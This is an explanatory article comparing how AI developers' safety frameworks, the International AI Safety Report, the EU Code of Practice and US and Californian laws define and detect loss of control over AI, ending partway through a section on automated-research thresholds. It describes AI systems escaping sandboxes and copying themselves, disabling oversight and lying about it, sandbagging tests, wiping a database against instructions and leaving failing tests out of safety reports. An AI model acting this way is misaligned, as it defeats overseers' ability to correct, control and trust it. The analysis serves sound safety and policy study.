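# How frontier safety frameworks and government reports define and detect loss of control

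## What loss of control means and how a safety framework tries to catch it

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Governments and companies define it differently, some far more broadly than others. The leading AI developers treat it as one of a handful of dangers that need rules in advance, alongside help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. They set out those rules in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the AI capabilities a developer regards as dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a version history for its framework that begins in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dates from the same year, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in May 2024.

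People can lose control of an AI system gradually or all at once. An imaginary developer, Marlow, can serve to illustrate both.

In slow erosion, people lose control gradually as they hand over work and decisions to AI systems or stop being able to follow what those systems do. At Marlow, for example, engineers begin by letting an AI system write routine test code. Some months later, it also reviews code written by other AI systems, because no human can read that much. By the following year, it proposes most of the experiments, runs them overnight and drafts the summary managers use to choose what to train next. Each step saves time and looks sensible to whoever approves it. Then a board member asks why the newest model went through a certain kind of training, and nobody can answer without asking the system. The off switch still works, but the staff no longer know enough to judge when to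 use it.

Suppose instead that Marlow's staff are testing a new agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) on a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. At two in the morning, the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet, steals a password and starts copies of itself on rented servers. An engineer sees the alert at eight and shuts down the exercise, but the copies keep running. This is sudden escape, in which people lose control in a single episode.

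Both stories are close to what developers describe. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports on a September 2026 post in which OpenAI warned that, as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it and may lose practical control over how AI develops. As for escape, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The two can also reinforce each other, because a company that uses AI systems to read its security logs depends on them to report an escape.

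### From a feared harm to a response

A framework addresses such worries in a series of steps. Someone describes how a model could cause harm, which the companies call a threat model. From this they derive a threshold, the stated level of capability, use or progress at which they call for more protection. They measure how close a model is to the threshold, somebody decides whether the model has reached it, and the company responds. If any step fails, the warning goes no further, and in Marlow's two misfortunes it would fail at different steps.

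A framework's choice of threat models does much to determine which capabilities it covers. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. They then define a Critical Capability Level, the framework's main kind of threshold, as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path, so a path that nobody foresees gets no threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses narrower criteria. The company tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

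Marlow's slow erosion would have trouble meeting that last condition, because the harm does not strike at a single instant and the managers could still reverse course for most of the time. OpenAI does track AI self-improvement, but its reason is that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration might be irremediable, so the framework covers erosion mainly in its fastest form. For escape, OpenAI places a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown among its Research Categories, which it studies but has not yet given thresholds because it considers the threat models too immature. It does, however, track the hacking skill that Marlow's agent needed.

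A threshold is harder to set for erosion than for sandbox escape. Whether an agent can get out of a given sandbox is close to a yes-or-no question, but Marlow's gradual handover has no such clear line because each new delegation looks much like the one before it. Any numerical threshold would be a convention, which people could dispute when it became inconvenient.

Escape can most easily go undetected at the measurement stage. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Google carries out its full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, with lighter checks on later versions. But Marlow's agent got out during a test, before anyone had thought of releasing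 it. Both companies leave room for earlier checks. OpenAI can select a version of a model still in development if its forecasts justify that, and Google says it applies its risk process at various points in development "as appropriate". These options narrow the gap, but the Hugging Face breach shows that it exists. A model might also underperform in a test on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Its framework then calls for either a test that overcomes this or a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI also treats any single test result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

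People must decide how to act on test results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reads them and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on Risk Reports, assessments that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Much therefore depends on judgement, and people can miss slow erosion even when they have the data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment with access to private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic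 risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The response can also fail, because an escape can happen faster than people can act. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at its High level. At its Critical level, it also requires them during development, and calls for halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. These measures work over weeks and months, but Marlow had only six hours and was asleep the whole time. Only defences already in place when the agent finds the flaw are of much use against a sudden escape.

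Erosion of control leaves time to act on a warning, but acting means giving up some of the AI's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in a post on November 30, 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. So even a company that wants to slow the process has started with a much shorter delay than its chief executive recommends.

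### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator is anything a company measures to judge how near a threshold is. A leading indicator changes before the danger arrives, while a lagging indicator changes only afterward. At Marlow, the share of code that no human reads would be a leading indicator of erosion, and the board member's unanswerable question is a lagging one.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a period of several months in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for instance four weeks. The weakness of the lagging indicator is its delay. If "several months" means three and each generation takes four weeks, about three new generations would exist before anyone could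 confirm the change.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of the people who build AI, is met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and finds it plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. Expectations give more time to respond than observations do, but are harder for outsiders to check. The difference mattered in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, a year of data could not show whether the rate had doubled. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the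 filing as quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Google sets separate "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, to give early warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold is close to a tripwire, which is an indicator with a set value that obliges someone to act. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google must assess how near the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. However, the plan may be to move the alert threshold, if Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

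The clearest lagging indicator of escape is a breach, though a small breach can also warn of a worse one. Developers can also look for weaknesses before an agent exploits them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face incident, the company has had teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. A success in such an exercise is a leading indicator, because engineers learn of the weakness while they can still fix it.

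### Capability, propensity and use

Indicators also differ in whether they measure a model's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) or its use (what people rely on it for). Suppose Marlow has a model with the capability to switch off the company's monitoring software. Whether the model would do so unasked is a matter of propensity. Whether Marlow has put it in charge of that software is a matter of use, which testing the model can't reveal.

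The frameworks set thresholds on different members of this trio, sometimes within one document. Google has a capability threshold for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at comparable cost. Another of its thresholds concerns use, and applies once the use of a model in AI development has substantially accelerated progress. Google accepts its own rate of progress as evidence for this, because it thinks no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards in terms of a model's "ability and propensity" together.

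In Anthropic's policy, the "Capability or usage threshold" for misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) combines heavy reliance, extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. It does not require any sign that the model is inclined to do harm. Anthropic considers that propensity afterwards, as part of its argument that the risk is tolerable. This order is sensible, since a developer that waited for proof of bad intent might wait until the harm was done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment that METR examined, also separates capability from propensity, with one claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and separate claims about known and unknown misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken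 the evidence on propensity in particular.

The distinction matters because erosion depends largely on how a model is used. Marlow could keep the same model for a year, with the same test scores, and still hand over most of its decisions. Escape depends more on capability, together with either a propensity to break out or a task that rewards it. Good evidence on propensity would not settle whether control is eroding either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an argument by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could slip from human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

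### The documents and their versions

Three of the four main documents are company frameworks. The fourth, the International AI Safety Report, is a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts and is not binding on developers.

| Document | Publisher | Version and date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | No later version known |
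| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Rewrite under way since August 2026; no finished replacement known |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Next review due by April 2027 at the latest |
| International AI Safety Report | International expert group | 2026 edition, February 2026 | No later edition known |

Version numbers matter because a threshold's meaning can change from one version of a policy to the next. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that a doubled rate of progress refers to the capabilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. Readers of version 3.0 could easily have confused the two.

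In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that the rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, apparently with the 2025 text still in force. By November, OpenAI had described new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

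## How government and international documents define loss of control

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts guide it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. Researchers often start from its definition of loss of control, and the wording of that definition changed between the first and second editions.

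### Whether people can regain control

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system (one that, like ChatGPT or Claude, can do many kinds of task) is operating "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first condition but changes the second, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

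The new ending changes which cases count as loss of control. The 2025 phrase "no clear path" describes what people know at the time. Suppose an agent copies itself onto servers in a dozen countries, and for two days nobody can see how to remove it. On the third day, a technician discovers that every copy depends on a single password and changes it. People had arguably lost control for two days under the 2025 wording, but not under the 2026 wording, because regaining control turned out to be easy. Now suppose everyone knows how to remove the copies, but doing so requires wiping and rebuilding half the computers in a national health service. The 2026 wording includes this case, while the 2025 wording leaves it in doubt because the path is clear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out this ambiguity in the first edition's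 wording. Stix also belonged to the writing group for the second edition.

Neither edition makes harm a condition of loss of control. The first draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. An AI system could likewise be impossible to remove and do only modest damage. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe scenarios, but they also write that the scenarios vary in severity, up to human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency planning, favours the 2026 definition because it treats that definition as limited to catastrophic or existential risks, a condition the definition does not include.

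### Active and passive loss

The 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against people, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising control. In active loss, a system might hide what it is doing or make itself hard to shut down. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Many studies have found people complacently following the recommendations of automated systems. A company or government may also delegate more than it would like to keep up with a rival.

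Someone could also cause active loss of control deliberately. According to the 2025 edition, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person could tell a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders. A few people might want to do this; the edition quotes a pioneer of machine learning who has argued that humanity should not resist being succeeded by AI.

Active loss of control is often sudden and passive loss is often gradual, but either kind can happen quickly or slowly. If an AI system asked for one more permission every month for a year while concealing what they were for, the loss would be active and gradual. If a government handed its air defences to AI in an afternoon because a rival had just done so, the loss would be passive and sudden. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys the distinctions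 in use, therefore lists speed as a separate distinction. Testers can look for active loss by examining a model's behaviour, but detecting passive loss requires examining the behaviour of people.

Passive loss has become less prominent in the Report. In 2025, passive loss had a paragraph and a place in a diagram, although most of the chapter was about active loss. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues mentioned it in a footnote and referred readers to the chapter on risks to human autonomy.

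*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) broadens the definition instead. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. It also adds two other routes to loss of control. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people no longer control their own institutions.

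### The conditions for active loss

The 2025 edition has two main requirements for active loss of control. AI systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, and they must use that capability. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a third requirement, that people deploy the systems in settings where the systems have, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. Opportunity depends on the importance of whatever a system is connected to, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions. For example, a model deployed as a customer-service chatbot has little chance of copying itself, but an account at a cloud-computing company would give it a much better chance.

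The 2026 Report lists seven capabilities: acting autonomously towards goals, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment), evading oversight, persuading people, and copying and adapting itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough for a loss of control. The longer 2025 list also included hacking, general research and the ability to develop AI. Leaving out AI development makes the 2026 list harder to compare with the company frameworks, which have thresholds for that ability. However, the Report does not claim that its list is complete, and it notes elsewhere in the chapter that automating AI research could accelerate a loss of control.

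A system might use its capabilities against people because someone instructs it to, but the more common worry is misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

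### What the evidence shows

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about their actions. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require, and they lost track of long tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

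Some of this was soon out of date. By July, Casper and Mindermann could cite agents that earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own running costs, and in the same month an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. Casper and Mindermann still described the new experimental results as evidence about component skills, such as replication and resistance to shutdown, not as evidence that any current system could cause a full loss of control. They called assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

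*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the laboratory evidence, using 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. The paper's overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their results pointed in opposite directions.

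Uuk and colleagues' result for situational awareness is harder to reconcile with the Report. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to show it reliably in experiments, whereas Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as "weakly implausible". In their view, the most rigorous study found evidence against it, and the two positive studies could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. The two groups may disagree partly because the term is broad. A model might know few facts about itself and still recognise a test. Uuk and colleagues reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025, and the later evidence that models recognise tests is stronger. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being in a test so often that the testers could not treat their results as reliable evidence of its alignment.

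Better experiments may not close all the gaps. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers could not responsibly produce realistic evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and survive would have to give it a real chance to do so. Uuk and colleagues also excluded passive loss from their review, and the 2025 edition notes that researchers have studied it particularly little. The evidence on both sides is therefore almost entirely about systems that resist people, with little about people who stop monitoring them.

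### How far experts disagree

Neither edition gives a probability for loss of control. The first describes three groups of experts: those who consider it implausible, those who consider it likely, and those who consider it a modest possibility that deserves attention because the consequences could be so severe. The second describes only two, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention. The change from three groups to two may only reflect a simpler summary, since neither chapter counts how many experts hold each view.

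Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Some sceptics argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument has become harder to make since the first edition, because models now regularly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, and monitoring is less reassuring if a model can fool it.

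People who worry about loss of control cite a theoretical argument as well as experiments. The argument is that an overseer might interfere with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to escape oversight whatever its goal. The 2025 edition gives the example of a machine whose only purpose is to fetch coffee, which gives it a reason to stop anyone switching it off. Some mathematical models support this conclusion, but an important one falsely assumes that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. Many of these mathematical models also assume that an AI system has goals, which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose AI models.

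Experts also disagree about timing. The January 2025 Report said that dangerous capabilities were unlikely to arrive within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not be ruled out. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is therefore about how fast AI will progress.

### Definitions in law

Companies do not have to act on the Report's definition. The definition in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more practical force, because the Code guides companies on how to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the Code's safety chapter. They must do so before major decisions such as releasing a new model in the EU.

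The Code's definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers the risks that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so the documents do not differ simply because separate groups of experts wrote them.

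Whether an incident counts as loss of control under the EU wording depends largely on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues argue that people could already be said to be losing control under that wording. Their examples include a model that cheats to get a high score on a test and a coding system that wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither example would meet the Report's definition, because people could easily take back control.

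The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, defines loss of control more broadly still. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which would count, including breaking an operator's rules, going beyond the scope the designers intended and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the last item, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity, so the bill, read literally, would cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French.

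California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, takes a much narrower approach. Stix and colleagues note that it includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The law does not define loss of control, but counts it as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, regardless of how long it lasts. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles, but the principle does not specify which cases count.

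The documents also differ on whose control matters. If thieves steal a model and it does whatever they ask, the developer has lost control of it. The theft still falls outside the Report's definition, which covers only systems outside "anyone's" control, because the thieves control the model. It could count as loss of control under the Senate bill, which refers to a system's designers and operators. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on the subject often leaves control undefined, though the 2025 edition of the Report defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

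| Document | Whose control, and over what | Is harm required? | Is permanence required? | Can a gradual loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's, over general-purpose AI systems | No | Nearly: no clear path back | Yes, passive loss included |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's, over general-purpose AI systems | No | Nearly: recovery extremely costly or impossible | Yes, but the chapter leaves passive loss aside |
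| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | People's, over advanced AI systems | No | Nearly: no clear path back | Yes, explicitly |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | People's, over a model | No | No | Yes, since speed is not a condition |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Unspecified, over a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Designers' and operators', over an AI system | Only in the catch-all item | No | Only if the system misbehaves |

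### Degrees of loss instead of a single line

Stix and colleagues think that these definitions vary too much for officials to act on. Officials may raise the alarm over minor incidents until people stop believing them, or miss an early warning because nobody agrees on what counts. The researchers looked for a definition in other industries, but found that the meaning varies even within a single industry. In aviation, for example, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can't command a drone.

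One proposal would replace the yes-or-no question of whether control has been lost with three degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

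Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where such events might fall, and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. They set the upper limit of Deviation at about $1.4 billion, the highest economic threshold in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Their graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which a loss of D dollars scores 100 × log(D) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A loss of $1 scores 0, the $1.4 billion limit scores 62 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100.

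The scheme lets officials rank a database deletion and an engineered pandemic on the same scale without treating them as the same kind of emergency. Its evidence is thin, though. The 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so all of them lie well above the limit for Deviation, the degree to which most of today's incidents would belong. And because each scenario's severity and persistence are based on the same cost estimate, the two axes measure the same thing. A week-long disaster and a ten-year decline with the same cost would be plotted at the same point. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect proxy and invite others to improve on it.

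They also leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, so the scheme is less useful for slow erosion of control than for escape. In principle, degrees should suit slow erosion well. The Report's definitions, by contrast, describe an end state in which people have lost control and have little or no prospect of regaining it, so a company halfway there has nothing to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses levels, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. It presents loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than instantly. With levels, Marlow's staff could record that control had slipped from one level to the next while they could still do something about it.

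### Two cases

Suppose that in one case, an AI agent at a company called Marlow escapes its sandbox on a Monday morning and runs on rented servers until engineers shut down every copy on Tuesday. It hurts nobody, and the clean-up costs a few thousand dollars. In a second case, no agent escapes, and Marlow's AI system writes the company's research, follows staff instructions and stops when told to, but the staff no longer understand the work well enough to judge it.

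| Definition | The agent that is out for a day | The research that nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No, unless a day without a clear path back is enough | Yes, as passive loss, if the staff have no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, recovery was cheap | Doubtful, and outside the chapter's focus |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No, unless a day without a clear path back is enough | Yes, if the staff have no clear path back |
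| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Possibly |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | No, it injured nobody | No, it injured nobody |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Yes | No, the system follows its instructions |
| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | As Deviation, the lowest degree | No clear place on the scale |

The EU definition is the only one that could cover both cases even if the loss of control is not long-lasting. It clearly covers the escape, because for a day nobody could reliably shut the agent down. Whether it covers the research case depends on the word "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down". If people must lose all three abilities, Marlow has not lost control, since its staff can still switch the system off. If losing one is enough, Marlow probably has lost control, because people who can't judge the work can't reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues use the second reading when they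 argue that a model that cheats on a test already meets the definition.

Under the Report and the Singapore Consensus, whether the research case counts as loss of control depends on what it would take to recover. Marlow could halt its AI research for a year while the staff learned to follow it again. That is a clear path to regaining control, so the case might not count under the Report's 2025 wording or the Singapore Consensus. Under the 2026 wording, the answer depends on how much recovery would cost, which in turn depends on Marlow's competitors. With no rivals, a year's pause would be expensive but bearable. In a close race, it might put the company out of business. The case could therefore count as loss of control in one market but not in another, even if the staff understood the research equally poorly in both.

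The case is close to current practice. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations, and warn that staff may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Such a developer could not rely on its records alone to tell whether it still had a clear path to regaining control, because AI systems would have produced many of them.

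## The thresholds for AI that automates AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for automated AI research, even though a model can be good at research without resisting anyone's orders. The developers fear that if they rely on such models, progress may become too fast for people to test and secure each new generation of models, and AI systems may come to produce the evidence that people use to judge whether those systems are safe.

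### Why faster research could mean less control

Suppose a developer needs ten weeks to test a new model and build safeguards for it. If a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, the safeguards are ready ten weeks before the next model. If one arrives every four weeks, the developer will have trained two more generations by the time the first model's safeguards are ready, and may already be using them to design another.

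OpenAI says it set its highest self-improvement threshold because new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to find and reduce them. The risks include those to human control of the AI itself. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic similarly warned investors in a stock-market filing that AI-assisted research could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and introduce safety measures.

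Acceleration would also leave less time to prepare for other dangers. Anthropic thinks that automating AI research alone could make threats in fields such as weapons development and robotics emerge very quickly. Google likewise worries that models with strong research abilities could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Faster research is dangerous if safety work falls behind, but it would also bring useful capabilities sooner, and developers could use the same systems for safety work.

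The concern about evidence applies even if progress stays slow. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer, asks its AI system to write the safety tests for its successor, run them and summarise the results. A misaligned system could leave out the one test its successor would fail, and the managers would read a report that looked thorough and was full of good results. Anthropic writes in its policy that once AI has automated AI research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being very capable of deception and of obscuring evidence. It therefore recommends that developers examine whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key evidence.

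These two problems make each other worse, because faster releases leave people less time to check new models and make it more tempting to let AI do the checking. Anthropic warns in its filing, as quoted by Zinner, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" in a way that could make them hard for any group of people to understand and control. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times.

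### Anthropic: replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because that field is easier to assess and is probably where AI systems are strongest. A model that transformed weapons research but did little for AI research would therefore not meet the threshold as Anthropic currently applies it.

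Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models pass either of two tests. To pass the replacement test, models must be able to replace the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. If those employees cost Anthropic $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would pass. Because the test allows for higher costs, models can pass before replacing the staff would save any money. However, models that could replace only 95% of the researchers would fail. The test measures capability, so models can pass without Anthropic replacing anyone. According to Zinner, the company wrote in November 2026 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to passing.

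The acceleration test requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at least twice as fast as both of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution, sustained over at least three generations of models. The first is hard to establish because Anthropic has to estimate how fast capabilities would improve today if its researchers didn't have much help from Claude.

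It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. The test would not be met if progress doubled because Anthropic hired twice as many researchers or bought far more chips. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard of proof, which makes sense for an early warning, since Anthropic could spend years trying to separate the effects of AI from those of extra staff and chips.

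#### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic explains the doubling in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used to train models triples, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together they produce a ninefold gain, which Anthropic calls an "effective scaleup". At double the rate of progress, a developer achieves two normal years' gains in one year, for a total gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

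Ninefold is only an example. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic estimated the actual yearly gain at about 35-fold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, for a total of about 1,200-fold (35 × 35).

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The numbers in its footnote can illustrate this. Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much and, generously, that this doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, from threefold to ninefold a year. The tools do not produce more chips, so computing power still only triples. The total gain is 3 × 9 = 27-fold a year, compared with the normal 3 × 3 = 9-fold. That is one and a half times the normal rate, because 27 = 9<sup>1.5</sup>.

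Reaching 81-fold in a year while computing power only triples would require algorithms to improve 27-fold, three times the normal pace (27 = 3<sup>3</sup>). Even doubling that normal pace might require researchers to become much more than twice as productive, because experiments have to share the same chips and researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

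#### How the test became harder to meet

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times. In March 2025, Anthropic separated its existing thresholds for AI research into two.

The threshold in version 3.1, from April 2026, was less demanding than the current one. Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, in July, it had added a comparison with the fastest sustained rate in the past. It also now required that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

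Suppose Anthropic measures progress with an index of AI capabilities. It expects a gain of 15 points a year without AI's help, but it once sustained 18 points a year without that help. The test would require 30 points a year under the April wording and 36 under the July wording. The change is reasonable because, under the April wording, Anthropic could have pessimistically assumed that progress without AI would have fallen to nine points a year, and then called 18 points a doubling even though people had achieved the same rate by themselves. Still, the new wording made the threshold harder to meet only four months before Anthropic announced that it had met it.

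Anthropic also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI already has an earlier threshold of this kind.

### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then fivefold speed

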